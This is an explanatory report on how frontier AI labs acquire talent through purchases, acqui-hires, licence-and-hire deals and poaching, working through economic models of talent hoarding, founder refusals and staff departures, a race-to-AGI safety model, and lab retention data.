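# Acqui-hiring and talent poaching among frontier AI labs: why founders refuse offers, and what departures do to safety-focused organisations

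## The kinds of deal, the bidders and the organisations they bid for

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, compete for a small number of researchers. A lab can try to buy the company those researchers work for, or it can hire them directly. In 2025 Meta tried both with Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had co-founded a year earlier. Sutskever refused to sell SSI, which was reportedly valued at $32 billion when Meta approached it. His refusal did not stop Meta from later hiring SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross (SiliconANGLE, *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta's new AI lab*, 2025). Sutskever took over as chief executive, and in a July message on SSI's website he said the company was "flattered" by potential buyers' interest but intended to finish its work (Safe Superintelligence,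 2025).

### Four ways to gain people

The most familiar kind of deal is a full purchase. The buyer acquires the target's shares, and with them its staff, technology, customers and debts, and the target's shareholders divide the price. An acqui-hire has the same legal form, but the buyer mainly wants to employ the company's staff and may have no use for its product. Only the motive differs, as Fridman (2026) points out in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, so US merger law treats the two identically.

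In an acqui-hire, the buyer acquires a whole company to get its engineers, even though they are free to quit. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, explains this using a 2013 article by the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky. In the Silicon Valley they described, a founder gained more prestige by "selling" a start-up than by resigning from it, and the investors got a payout that let them feel fairly treated. The arrangement also had a tax advantage, because money that engineers received through their shares counted as a capital gain, not salary.

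In a licence-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acqui-hire, the bidder hires a start-up's leaders and the engineers it wants, and pays the start-up for a usually non-exclusive licence to its technology. It doesn't buy the start-up, which remains a separate company. Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with the chatbot start-up Inflection. Nearly all of Inflection's roughly seventy employees moved to Microsoft, which paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

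According to Hutchinson, a buyer that mainly wants the people still pays for a licence because the fee heads off lawsuits from investors, who might otherwise accuse the founders and directors of breaching their duties to shareholders. Fridman also sees the fee as mainly a way to repay the investors, and she adds that the parties could easily move money from the licence to the promise not to sue if regulators began to scrutinise licences. The headline figure for a licence-and-hire deal therefore doesn't show what the buyer thought the technology or the people were worth, and it may or may not include the new pay packages.

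The structure also affects how regulators treat the deal. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large acquisition in the United States must notify the competition authorities and wait up to thirty days before closing. Buyers have behaved as though licence-and-hire deals fall outside the Act. Fridman thinks they may be wrong, because regulators already treat know-how as an asset when they order merging companies to sell parts of themselves, and an asset that can be sold can also be acquired. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into the Inflection deal but had published no findings by May 2026.

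Avoiding review is probably only part of the motive. Tech Brew's *Windsurf drama shows how poaching is a new norm for AI deals* relays another explanation, that buyers can absorb a team faster this way. That would explain why the deals continued after the Biden administration, which enforced antitrust law more strictly, left office. The two motives are hard to separate because much of the delay in an ordinary purchase comes from waiting for regulators.

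The last route is poaching, in which a lab hires a rival's employees one by one or in groups. It makes no deal with their employer, so the employer gets nothing.

| Route | Who gets the money | Who moves | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | All shareholders, after any investors with a prior claim | The whole company | Nothing separate |
| Acqui-hire | All shareholders, in the same order | The staff the buyer wants | Products the buyer may close |
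| Licence-and-hire deal | The start-up, which mostly repays its investors; the people hired, through new pay | Founders and chosen staff | A legally separate company, with its technology and the remaining staff |
| Poaching | The people hired | Individuals or groups | The whole company, without them |

Real deals don't always fit one of these categories. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive and some of its engineers. This went further than a licence-and-hire deal but was not a full purchase. A month later Google hired the leaders of the coding start-up Windsurf. For a couple of days the remaining employees seemed to be stuck at a company that had lost its leaders, until another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the business.

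### How start-ups pay, and who gets paid first

How much those employees stood to lose depends on how start-ups pay. Start-ups pay partly in cash and partly in shares or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees earn the shares or options gradually, which is called vesting. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the market standard for employees is four years of vesting with a one-year cliff, which means that nothing vests during the first year.

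An engineer might be promised 48,000 shares on the monthly schedule that another law firm, DLA Piper, describes as standard. If she leaves after eleven months, she keeps none of them. On her first anniversary 12,000 vest, and then 1,000 vest each month until the end of the fourth year. A rival hiring her at month thirty would have to make up for the 18,000 shares she would forfeit. Just before her first anniversary, it would have to make up for all 48,000, although they may not be worth much if the start-up is young and its prospects are doubtful.

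Even vested shares can pay their holders little or nothing when a company is sold, because investors usually hold a class of share with a liquidation preference, which is a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Hutchinson gives the standard as "1x", meaning that investors first recover the amount they put in. Suppose investors have put $400 million into a start-up for 40% of it, and the company sells for $500 million. The investors can take their $400 million first, which leaves at most $100 million for the founders and staff, although their 60% stake would be worth $300 million if the proceeds were divided by ownership. If the company sells for $400 million or less, the founders and staff get nothing. Wellfound's *9 Terms You'll See In Your Startup Equity Offer* warns job-seekers that this has left employees with worthless shares even in sales that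 looked good from outside.

The same arithmetic explains why licence-and-hire deals are unpopular with the employees who don't get hired. When Amazon took the founders of the start-up Adept in 2024, Adept's investors recovered only the $414 million they had put in. A fee that only repays investors leaves nothing for ordinary shareholders, and Fridman writes that the equity of employees left behind often becomes worthless. People deciding whether to join a start-up now have to guess whether the founders would take them along in such a deal.

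Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, because they have no open market. For a long time, staff waited for the company to be sold or listed on a stock market. Cable (2025) calls this arrangement "mutual lock-in" and contrasts it with the secondary markets that have since emerged. Many large private companies now hold tender offers, in which staff can sell some of their shares, typically to investors and at a set price. Employees who can turn some shares into cash have less need to move to a richer employer, but they also have less reason to stay until a listing.

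Labs compete on how much they pay and on how soon researchers can turn that pay into cash. Fortune (2026), in a January report on departures from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, described packages from Google and Meta that vested fast enough for researchers to sell shares within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private then, but both had talked of listing within a year or two. A lab founded in 2024 or 2025 could offer neither quickly saleable shares nor the prospect of an early listing, only a larger stake with a much less certain payoff.

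### Why a few people cost so much

Tech Brew put Meta's offers to OpenAI researchers in 2025 at up to $100 million each. Scarcity partly explains offers of this size. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. That is a small workforce for an industry of this size, and presumably only a small fraction of those people have made the main decisions in training a frontier model. Only a handful of employers could have given them that experience.

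Much of what they know is also unwritten. A published paper describes the method that worked, but rarely the failed attempts or the early signs that a costly training run was going wrong. A lab without this knowledge has to learn it through its own failures. In Fridman's view, the core of an AI start-up's value is the "unwritten knowledge" of its employees, a phrase she takes from a regulator's order in a 2019 case about a food distributor. The licence-and-hire deals give her view some support. After Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, people who worked on AI at Google told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage Hutchinson quotes, that they didn't know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed.

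The other part of the explanation is computing. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI, and Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture* relays Bloomberg's figure of $5 billion. The partnership is meant to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. A $100 million pay package is 2% of that sum, so it pays for itself if one person's judgement lets a lab get even a few per cent more out of a computing budget of that size. The comparison is crude, because Nvidia has not confirmed the sum, some of it may be spent on other things, and a package that large normally pays out over several years. But it shows why a lab with such a budget might consider a seemingly absurd salary reasonable.

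Offers also include computing power. Fridman cites reports that Meta promised recruits a set number of chips for their own research. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, researchers said they cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some also saw a reason to take the money soon, because they expected AI systems to automate more of the research and their own bargaining power to fall.

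### The bidders and their targets

**Meta**, the owner of Facebook, has bid most openly, and in 2025 it gathered its recruits in a superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI. **Google DeepMind**, which makes the Gemini models, was an independent London start-up until Google bought it in 2014. It both hires from rivals and loses people to them, and in August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become its chairman. **OpenAI**, the maker of ChatGPT, also bids, and the founders of several of its competitors used to work there. Former OpenAI employees started **Anthropic**, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia appear mostly as buyers in licence-and-hire deals.

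Many new companies, often called neolabs, have grown up around these. Fortune (2026), in a September report on the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence, uses the word for frontier AI companies founded in the past two years, many of them by veterans of the older labs. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* adds that they put long-term research ahead of immediate profit. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist*, reported in October 2026, of 29 neolabs founded in two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

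Radical Ventures, an investment firm, counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion of funding over three years, so the totals depend a good deal on what is included. The money is also very unevenly spread. *The Economist* puts SSI's funding alone at $8 billion, which would be about a third of its total for all 29. A company with a celebrated team and no product is close to an ideal target for a buyer, because nearly all of its value lies in people who can leave to join the buyer.

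An organisation counts as safety-focused here if its founding documents or stated purpose put the safety of advanced AI among its main aims, regardless of its later conduct or whether those commitments are binding. SSI is the clearest case. In the founding statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, its founders made safe superintelligence their only goal and promised to protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Anthropic also qualifies, because its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI qualifies because its 2018 charter includes long-term safety among its principles. Google DeepMind is a borderline case, since it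 describes its mission as building AI responsibly but is a division of a much larger company. Meta does not qualify.

**Thinking Machines Lab** is a useful comparison with SSI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it within a year of SSI's launch, and it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Its stated aim, in Singh's summary, is AI that extends human will and judgement. It has a different central purpose from SSI, but similar origins and wealthy backers, and it has also lost co-founders to larger rivals. If the two companies fared similarly when bidders approached them, that would be weak evidence that a safety mission does little to keep people from leaving, because the sample is only two companies.

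### Where the evidence comes from

Economists have modelled why firms bid for teams. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023), for example, shows that a firm can profit from talent hoarding, which means taking on a team partly to keep it from a rival that could use it better. Such a model can show that the motive makes sense, but not how often firms act on it. Employment records show who joined or left a lab but not why, and they miss people who leave no public trace. Researchers have also studied what happens to scientific work after a sudden loss, such as an unexpected death. Because these losses happen by chance, their effects are easier to isolate, but a colleague who dies does not take her knowledge to a competitor. Press reports supply names and prices, but their sources are often anonymous people with a stake in the story, and they miss offers that nobody leaked. Company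 filings and contracts give the exact terms that bind a lab and its staff, though there may be some that nobody would ever enforce.

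## Economic models of why labs bid and when a founder refuses

A firm may have good reason to buy a team that it can't use well. *Startup Acquisitions*, a model of talent hoarding by Jean-Michel Benkert, Igor Letina and Shuo Liu, explains why. Its June 2025 version is simple enough to work through with a few numbers. The same numbers help show what happens when the founder doesn't want to sell, which the three economists left aside.

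### Buying a team to keep it from a rival

In this model, two equal firms compete in one market. A start-up operates in an unrelated market, so neither firm can gain by removing a future competitor, which is the usual worry when large companies buy small ones. Either firm can buy the start-up, close it and employ its staff. The staff may be a good or poor match for each firm, and each firm knows only its own match. One firm finds the start-up first and can bid for it. If it doesn't bid, or the founder turns it down, the other firm can bid, and then the bidding ends.

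Suppose each firm earns 100 and the start-up earns 10. A well-matched buyer would earn 130 after buying the start-up, more than the 110 the two earn separately. A poorly matched buyer would earn 105, so the purchase would reduce their combined earnings by 5. The firm that misses out would face a stronger rival and earn only 70 if the rival's match is good, or 90 if it is poor. The buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it pays 10, the least the founder would accept.

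| Outcome | Buyer, after paying 10 | Other firm | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys | – | 100 (each firm) | 10 |
| A well-matched firm buys | 120 | 70 | 10 |
| A poorly matched firm buys | 95 | 90 | 10 |

The game is easiest to solve from the end. The second firm, moving last, doesn't have to consider what its rival will do next. It buys the start-up if its match is good, because 120 is more than 100, and otherwise leaves it alone, because 95 is less.

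The first firm can predict all this. If it is a poor match and buys anyway, it earns 95. If it holds back, it earns 100 when the second firm is also a poor match, but only 70 when the second firm is a good one. If λ is the chance that the second firm is a good match, holding back earns 100 − 30λ on average, so buying is at least as good when λ is 1/6 or more.

In general, let F be a firm's ordinary profit, S the start-up's profit, B what a poorly matched buyer earns before paying, and D what a firm earns when its rival makes a good match. The poorly matched firm buys when

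λ × (F − D) ≥ (F + S) − B.

The left side is the chance of a well-matched rival times the damage that rival would do. The right side is the value lost to the poor match. This is the threshold in the paper's first proposition, in simpler notation. At even odds, the firm in the example accepts a loss of 5 to avoid an expected loss of 15.

A well-matched first firm always buys. When λ exceeds one in six, a poorly matched first firm buys too, so an outsider who sees the purchase learns nothing about whether the buyer can use the team.

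Hoarding people wastes more than hoarding technology because a firm can license a patent it can't use well to a rival that can, and share the gain, but it can't resell its researchers. Benkert, Letina and Liu also find that when a start-up has both good people and good technology, the option to resell the technology makes hoarding the people more likely, because the resale covers part of the cost.

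A firm can also buy a stake in the start-up and leave the team where it is. In the model, this helps the firm only if the stake gives it some power to block a sale to its rival. Buying a stake destroys less value than a full purchase by a poorly matched firm, but it is cheaper, so firms do it when they would otherwise have done nothing.

### When the motive to hoard weakens

The assumption that buyers bid one after another matters a great deal. It suits a young start-up that few people have heard of, and *Startup Acquisitions* supports it with a Federal Trade Commission study of smaller purchases by five large technology companies between 2010 and 2019. About 65% of those deals cost less than $25 million, and more than half of the targets had fewer than ten employees. SSI is very different from those targets, with a reported valuation of $32 billion, and every large lab knew about it from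 the day it opened.

The outcome changes if both firms bid at once and know each other's match. The well-matched firm would pay up to 40, because it earns 130 if it gets the team and 90 if its rival does. The poorly matched firm would pay up to 35, the difference between 105 and 70. The team goes where it is most useful, and a founder who plays the bidders off against each other can get as much as 40 for a company that earns 10, much of it because each bidder wants to keep the team from the other.

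A small change in the numbers can reverse this result. If the well-matched firm expected to earn 96 instead of 90 after losing to the poorly matched firm, it would pay only 34, and the poorly matched firm would win. According to the paper, such cases are unlikely where firms sell much the same product, but possible where each has many loyal customers.

A founder with bargaining power also makes hoarding harder. If she can claim half of the gain from any deal, the first bidder must compensate her for what she might get by waiting for the second, and the threshold in the example rises from one in six to one in four. It rises to one in two if she can claim all of the gain. With other numbers, a founder with enough bargaining power can prevent hoarding altogether.

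Adding competitors can increase or reduce hoarding. With very many firms, hoarding disappears because each has little to lose from any one rival's purchase. But going from two firms to three can make it more common, because the chance that another firm is a good match also rises. A dominant firm is more prone to hoard than its challenger if it has more to lose and can put improvements to use faster. Only a handful of labs compete at the frontier, so the result for very many firms gives little reason to expect hoarding to disappear among them.

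For a famous start-up, the model therefore gives only weak grounds for suspecting a bidder of hoarding talent, and better grounds for expecting a very high price. It also leaves out a motive that probably matters for AI labs, which is to remove a potential competitor such as SSI.

### What independence is worth to a founder

The founder in the *Startup Acquisitions* model sells to anyone who matches her company's profit. Real founders sometimes refuse far more than that. The example can represent this with one extra term, which is not in the paper. Suppose the founder values her company's independence at v, in the same units as profit, perhaps because she enjoys running it or expects harm if a buyer puts her team's work into products too early. Her reservation price, the lowest offer she would accept, then rises from 10 to 10 + v.

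This example assumes that a rival has an even chance of being a good match. A poorly matched firm earns 95 − v if it buys now and expects 85 if it holds back, so it drops out when v exceeds 10. A well-matched firm bidding last earns 120 − v if it buys and 100 if it doesn't, so it drops out when v exceeds 20.

A well-matched firm that bids first also stops at a v of 20. It would accept a v as high as 35 if it feared losing the team to its rival, but the rival won't pay once v is above 20, so holding back is worth 100 again. A founder who convinces everyone that she won't sell therefore removes the bidders' fear of losing the team to a rival. If they doubt her, some of that fear returns.

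For values of v between 10 and 20, the founder's reluctance helps even by a purely commercial standard, because she refuses the buyer that would waste the team but still accepts the one that would use it. Above 20, her reluctance also prevents a sale that would have raised the combined profit of the buyer and the start-up from 110 to 130, although the other firm would have lost 30. How to judge that refusal depends on what v stands for. If the founder just likes being in charge, the two companies give up 20 of profit for her enjoyment. If v is her honest estimate of harm to other people, and she is right, the profit figures leave out an important harm.

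The founder's ownership stake also affects whether she refuses. Suppose she controls the votes but owns only a quarter of the shares, so she gets 5 of an extra 20 on the price. A personal attachment worth a little more than 5 is then enough to make her refuse every buyer in the example, while her investors give up 15. The buyer can try to change her mind by paying her separately, which licence-and-hire deals allow.

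The management scholar Noam Wasserman describes a similar choice between being rich and being king. Founders who bring in outside money and experienced managers tend to own a smaller share of a more valuable company and have less control over it. His distinction helps explain why a refusal needn't be a financial mistake. But a safety-minded founder doesn't fit neatly into either category, because she may want control only as a means to other ends.

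### Why a refusal doesn't hold the staff

A founder can refuse to sell the company, but her researchers decide for themselves whether to accept offers. Each has a reservation price that depends on whether their colleagues stay or leave.

In a hypothetical lab of ten researchers, each holds shares worth 40 if at least seven of them stay and 5 if fewer do, because the research can survive only three departures. A rival offers everyone 30. A researcher who expects the others to stay will stay too, since 40 is more than 30, but one who expects them to leave will also leave, since 30 is more than 5. Both outcomes are stable, and a rumour could move the lab from one to the other.

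Even without rumours, the rival can offer 41 to four of the researchers, who will accept regardless of what they expect their colleagues to do. The other six then know their shares are about to be worth 5, so it is rational for them to take 30, even though none of them dislikes the company or has stopped believing in its purpose. The rival spends 164 on the four and 180 on the six, for a total of 344, to hire ten researchers whose shares were together worth 400.

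*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2023) applies the same "divide and conquer" logic to two researchers who can produce only as a team. The buyer pays one of them enough that she would move whatever the other does. It can then hire the other at the lowest going wage, without compensating him for the satisfaction he got from his old job, because that satisfaction depended on a team that no longer exists.

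A company can defend itself through how it pays people. Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025), in *Worker Runs*, model departures that set off further departures, as in a bank run, and ask how a firm can prevent them most cheaply. One of their answers is to pay equally good workers differently. In the ten-person lab, the founder could replace six people's shares with guaranteed cash of just over 30 each, so that those six have no reason to take the rival's general offer. With six colleagues certain to stay, each of the remaining four can bring the number to seven by staying, so she can safely keep her shares. The weakness is that a start-up with no revenue has to find about 180 in cash and still match any larger offers aimed at individuals.

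Ordinary vesting shares also help a bit, because when someone leaves and forfeits unvested shares, those who stay own a larger fraction of the company. In an example from Hoffmann and Vladimirov, two workers at a firm with 100 existing shares are each due 50 new ones. Each owns 25% of the company if both stay, but if one leaves, the other owns 33%. The larger stake makes up for a modest fall in the firm's value, but not for a collapse. Even if the ten researchers owned their whole lab and the four leavers forfeited everything, each of the other six would hold shares worth about 8, well short of 30.

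Some evidence suggests that departures spread. Hoffmann and Vladimirov cite an industry study of more than ten million workers in which one resignation was associated with a 9% higher probability of another in the same team. The association was two to three times stronger in small teams. Shared causes, such as a bad manager, presumably explain some of it, rather than one person following another. A 9% increase is also far from the total collapse in the ten-person example, which assumes that a fourth departure ruins everything.

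Staff who can leave together also gain power over the people who run the company. In slides also titled *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, prepared for a workshop at the UK's competition authority, Nocke, Bar-Isaac and Johnson (2025) point to OpenAI, where employees overturned a board decision by threatening to move to Microsoft. The board could legally have refused, but the company could then have lost most of its staff.

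### Why pay for the company at all

The hoarding model assumes that rivals buy companies, but it doesn't explain why a rival would pay a company's shareholders if it can hire the researchers directly.

Bar-Isaac and colleagues think the buyer pays to eliminate a competing employer. In their model, a start-up's investors decide whether to sell, and the researcher values working there for its own sake, perhaps because she believes in its mission. In a numerical illustration, she produces 100 at the start-up and 130 at the buyer, the lowest wage either can pay is 30, and working at the start-up is worth an extra 20 to her.

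To poach her, the buyer has to outbid a start-up that would pay up to 100 to keep her, and also compensate her for losing the start-up's mission, which is worth 20 to her. It pays 120 and keeps 10. The buyer can instead buy the start-up for 70, the profit its investors would have made while paying her 30. She then has no other suitable employer, so the buyer also pays her 30. Its total cost is 100 and it keeps 30. It saves 20 because it no longer has to compensate her for losing the mission.

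The purchase can happen even when the move is a waste. If she would produce only 110 at the buyer, poaching fails because no wage the buyer can afford makes up for what she would give up, but buying the company still earns the buyer 10.

This is probably the most useful result in the literature for a safety-focused organisation. Staff who care about a mission are expensive to poach, but their attachment doesn't make the company harder to buy. By refusing to sell, the founder or board therefore protects the staff's interest in keeping jobs they prefer to better-paid ones elsewhere, as long as enough of their colleagues stay to keep those jobs worth having.

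In a second version of the model, refusing an offer leaves the start-up with less to gain. Suppose the researcher produces 100 at the start-up and only 90 at the buyer, and has no preference between them. If the buyer is certain to try poaching her after a failed bid, the start-up will have to pay her 90 to keep her, which leaves a profit of 10 instead of 70. Its investors should therefore accept any offer above 10. The threat of poaching lowers the minimum price they should accept by 60, and the researcher ends up where she is less productive. Meta's hiring of Daniel Gross after SSI turned down its offer followed the same order, although this doesn't show that anyone at Meta planned it.

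On the whole, the wage-power account does not fit frontier labs very well. It needs a market with so few suitable employers that buying one of them leaves the researcher with nowhere else to work. Bar-Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that other potential acquirers would weaken the motive to buy. A researcher with offers from Meta, Google and OpenAI will not work for the lowest going wage. The account is more convincing for narrow specialists, or for junior staff whom only one lab has noticed.

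An older explanation is that buyers and engineers were mostly following social norms backed by informal sanctions. Coyle and Polsky (2013) reached this conclusion in *Acqui-hiring* after interviewing entrepreneurs, venture capitalists, buyers' representatives and lawyers in Silicon Valley. The law didn't require buyers to acquire the startup. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, as Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) pointed out. But the engineers wanted to stay on good terms with their investors, which was the first reason Coyle gave in an interview for Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012). An engineer who abandons her investors may need them again for her next company.

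Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for splitting the price between engineers and investors, and predicted that a norm of giving investors their money back would develop. Amazon's deal with Adept eleven years later, in which investors only got their money back, looks very much like an example of that norm. But fear of lawsuits would lead to the same payment, so the deal doesn't show which explanation is right. It is also unclear how much a reputation among investors still matters to someone offered $100 million, who may never need to raise money again.

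Selby and Mayer, cited briefly in *Startup Acquisitions*, give a more practical reason for buying the company, which is to get the whole team. This seems sensible, and the ten-person example shows how badly a team can fragment when its members decide one by one. Bar-Isaac and colleagues aren't persuaded, because firms regularly hire whole teams of specialists without buying their employer. Both views can be right if buying the company makes it easier to keep a team together but isn't the only way to do so. Licence-and-hire deals give the sceptics some support, since Microsoft got nearly all of Inflection's staff without buying the company.

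### The safety case for merging

There is a serious argument that a founder who cares about safety should want to merge, although refusal has so far looked like the option that protects a mission.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

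In the version where nobody knows how capable anyone is, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, each has a 1-in-n chance of winning. A team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, so when there are more teams, each expects to lose less by being careless. The teams settle at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Here μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and e measures how much each team minds another one winning. With both set to 1, the probability of disaster is 80% for five teams, 75% for four and 50% for two. If the teams mind another one winning only half as much (e = 0.5), it is 60% for five and zero for two.

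Those percentages illustrate how mergers could help, by reducing the number of teams and perhaps also their hostility to one another, though they aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. But they found that extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

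Poaching from a lab that survives doesn't have the same benefit, because the number of teams stays the same. It may also increase the danger, which in this model is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, because researchers who change employers bring some idea of how far their old lab has got.

By this argument, a safety-focused founder who refuses every offer keeps an extra team in the race. But the model assumes that all teams have the same preferences and take risks only because of competition, so it makes no difference who runs the merged team. In reality, it could matter a great deal. Suppose a careful lab's system would go wrong 10% of the time and a careless lab's 40%, and each lab is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is then 25%. If the careless lab buys the careful one and stays in charge, the merger reduces the risk only if weaker competition or the influence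 of its new colleagues brings the careless lab's own risk below 25%. If the careful lab takes over, the risk falls to 10% without any such change.

Whether a safety-minded founder should sell therefore depends mostly on the buyer and on whether she will keep any authority after the sale. A merger may not even reduce the number of teams for long. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers who dislike their new owner can start another lab.

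In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried about a late race with no time for adequate precautions. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

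The clause addressed the worry about careless buyers by covering only projects that shared OpenAI's values. But it left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no one outside the company to decide whether a rival qualified. It also promised only assistance, which is much less than a merger, so OpenAI could have kept the promise without giving up its independence.

The promise may no longer hold. In April, OpenAI's chief executive set out a new list of principles for the company, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which omits the clause. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside. However, Altman didn't expressly withdraw the Charter, and it was still on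 OpenAI's website in June. At the least, OpenAI no longer lists the promise among its main principles, and the new wording has no trigger that an outsider could check.

### Telling the motives apart

None of these models can explain why a particular lab made a particular bid. The quantities that matter most, such as how well a team suits a buyer or how much damage a rival could do with it, are private estimates made by a few executives. A purchase can also have several motives. A lab might want a team's skills, want to keep the team from a competitor, and pay the startup's investors to avoid a dispute.

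The theories make different predictions. If hoarding is common, *Startup Acquisitions* implies that dominant firms should do more of it and that acquired staff should face more hiring and firing, with layoffs likely in an industry-wide downturn, when a firm no longer fears that its rival wants the same people. If wage power is the motive, acquired staff should earn less than equally good people whom the buyer poached. If reputation is the motive, investors should get their money back even when the buyer has no use for the technology. The licence-and-hire deals fit the reputation prediction best, but they are few, and the press reports the largest ones. The academic work grew out of much smaller purchases. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a count of 98 technology acqui-hires between 2009 and 2013, with an average of about six workers each.

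Refusals are even harder to interpret. When a founder turns down an offer, outsiders learn only that it was below her reservation price. She may value independence highly, or she may expect the company to be worth more next year, which is plausible for a fast-growing AI start-up. Her own explanation doesn't settle the question, because a founder holding out for more money also has reason to talk about the mission. Accepting a lower bid from a buyer that agreed to binding safety conditions would be stronger evidence that she cares about safety, since a desire for money or control wouldn't explain that choice.

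## What employment records show about staying and leaving

If a mission makes staff expensive to poach, as Bar-Isaac and colleagues' model implies, a safety-focused lab should lose fewer people than a rival that pays about as well. Employment records allow a rough test of this prediction. They cover thousands of researchers whose moves the news never reports, and they usually show where people went, but not what anyone offered them.

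### How researchers trace careers

Most figures on hiring and departures at AI labs come from online professional profiles. A data company collects millions of public profiles, notes the employers and dates on each, and counts a change of employer as a departure from one firm and an arrival at another. SignalFire (2025), which tracks more than 650 million people, takes its retention figures from LinkedIn and warns that users report their own histories, sometimes with mistakes or missing dates.

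People tend to update their profiles some time after they move, so data for the most recent months are the least reliable. Some researchers have no profile. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, relays reports that Google DeepMind has held some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary. During that period they no longer work for DeepMind, but their profiles may still list it as their employer. Profiles also don't give the reason for a move, so a resignation over safety looks the same as a dismissal or a departure for a better offer.

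Payroll records are more complete. Those held by the US Census Bureau cover about 95% of private-sector jobs and show each worker's employer and earnings every quarter. But they don't include job roles or distinguish resignations from dismissals, and researchers get them years late. A third kind of study tracks inventors through patents, which name both the inventor and the employer, but inventors who stop filing patents can no longer be tracked.

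### How many recruits stay for two years

SignalFire's May 2025 report gives two-year retention rates of 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. The rate is the share of recruits still at the company at the end of their second year. SignalFire studied 2023 and 2024, so the figures cover people who joined by about the start of 2023. Nolan's article describes these people as employees hired "over the last two years", which would include recent recruits who had hardly had time to leave.

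Anthropic keeps 80% of its recruits for two years, which means it loses about 11% of those remaining each year. The equivalent figures are 12% for DeepMind, 18% for OpenAI and 20% for Meta. SignalFire (2026) estimates that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year. That figure includes long-serving staff, who generally leave less often than recent recruits, so Anthropic's 11% is probably good but not extraordinary.

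The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much, since it would amount to four people in a group of 200 recruits. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because its AI division has no LinkedIn page of its own, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Meta keeps AI researchers.

SignalFire also reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. These ratios depend heavily on the sizes of the labs. Suppose one lab has 2,000 engineers, another has 400, and 1% of each group moves to the other lab in a year. Twenty people go one way and four go the other, a ratio of 5 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. SignalFire's note on its methods doesn't mention adjusting for size, and SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving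 staff made some of the imbalance predictable.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm with about $3 billion under management, invests in AI companies and promotes its data to founders, so it has a reason to publicise striking findings. Its June 2026 report has no newer retention or movement figures for individual labs. In the report's pooled data for six labs, 9.2% of employees work in human resources and recruiting, a higher share than at the large technology companies.

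### Why a high hiring ratio can mislead

In August 2026, Zeki compiled more recent data on 20,900 researchers and engineers from public information. The company left out managers and executives, so a departure like Daniel Gross's from SSI would not appear.

Nolan reports Zeki's arrivals-to-departures ratios, which are the number of people a lab hired in a period divided by the number who left. In 2025 the ratio was 22 for Anthropic, 5.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta. DeepMind's fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, though Zeki compiled its data weeks before that quarter ended.

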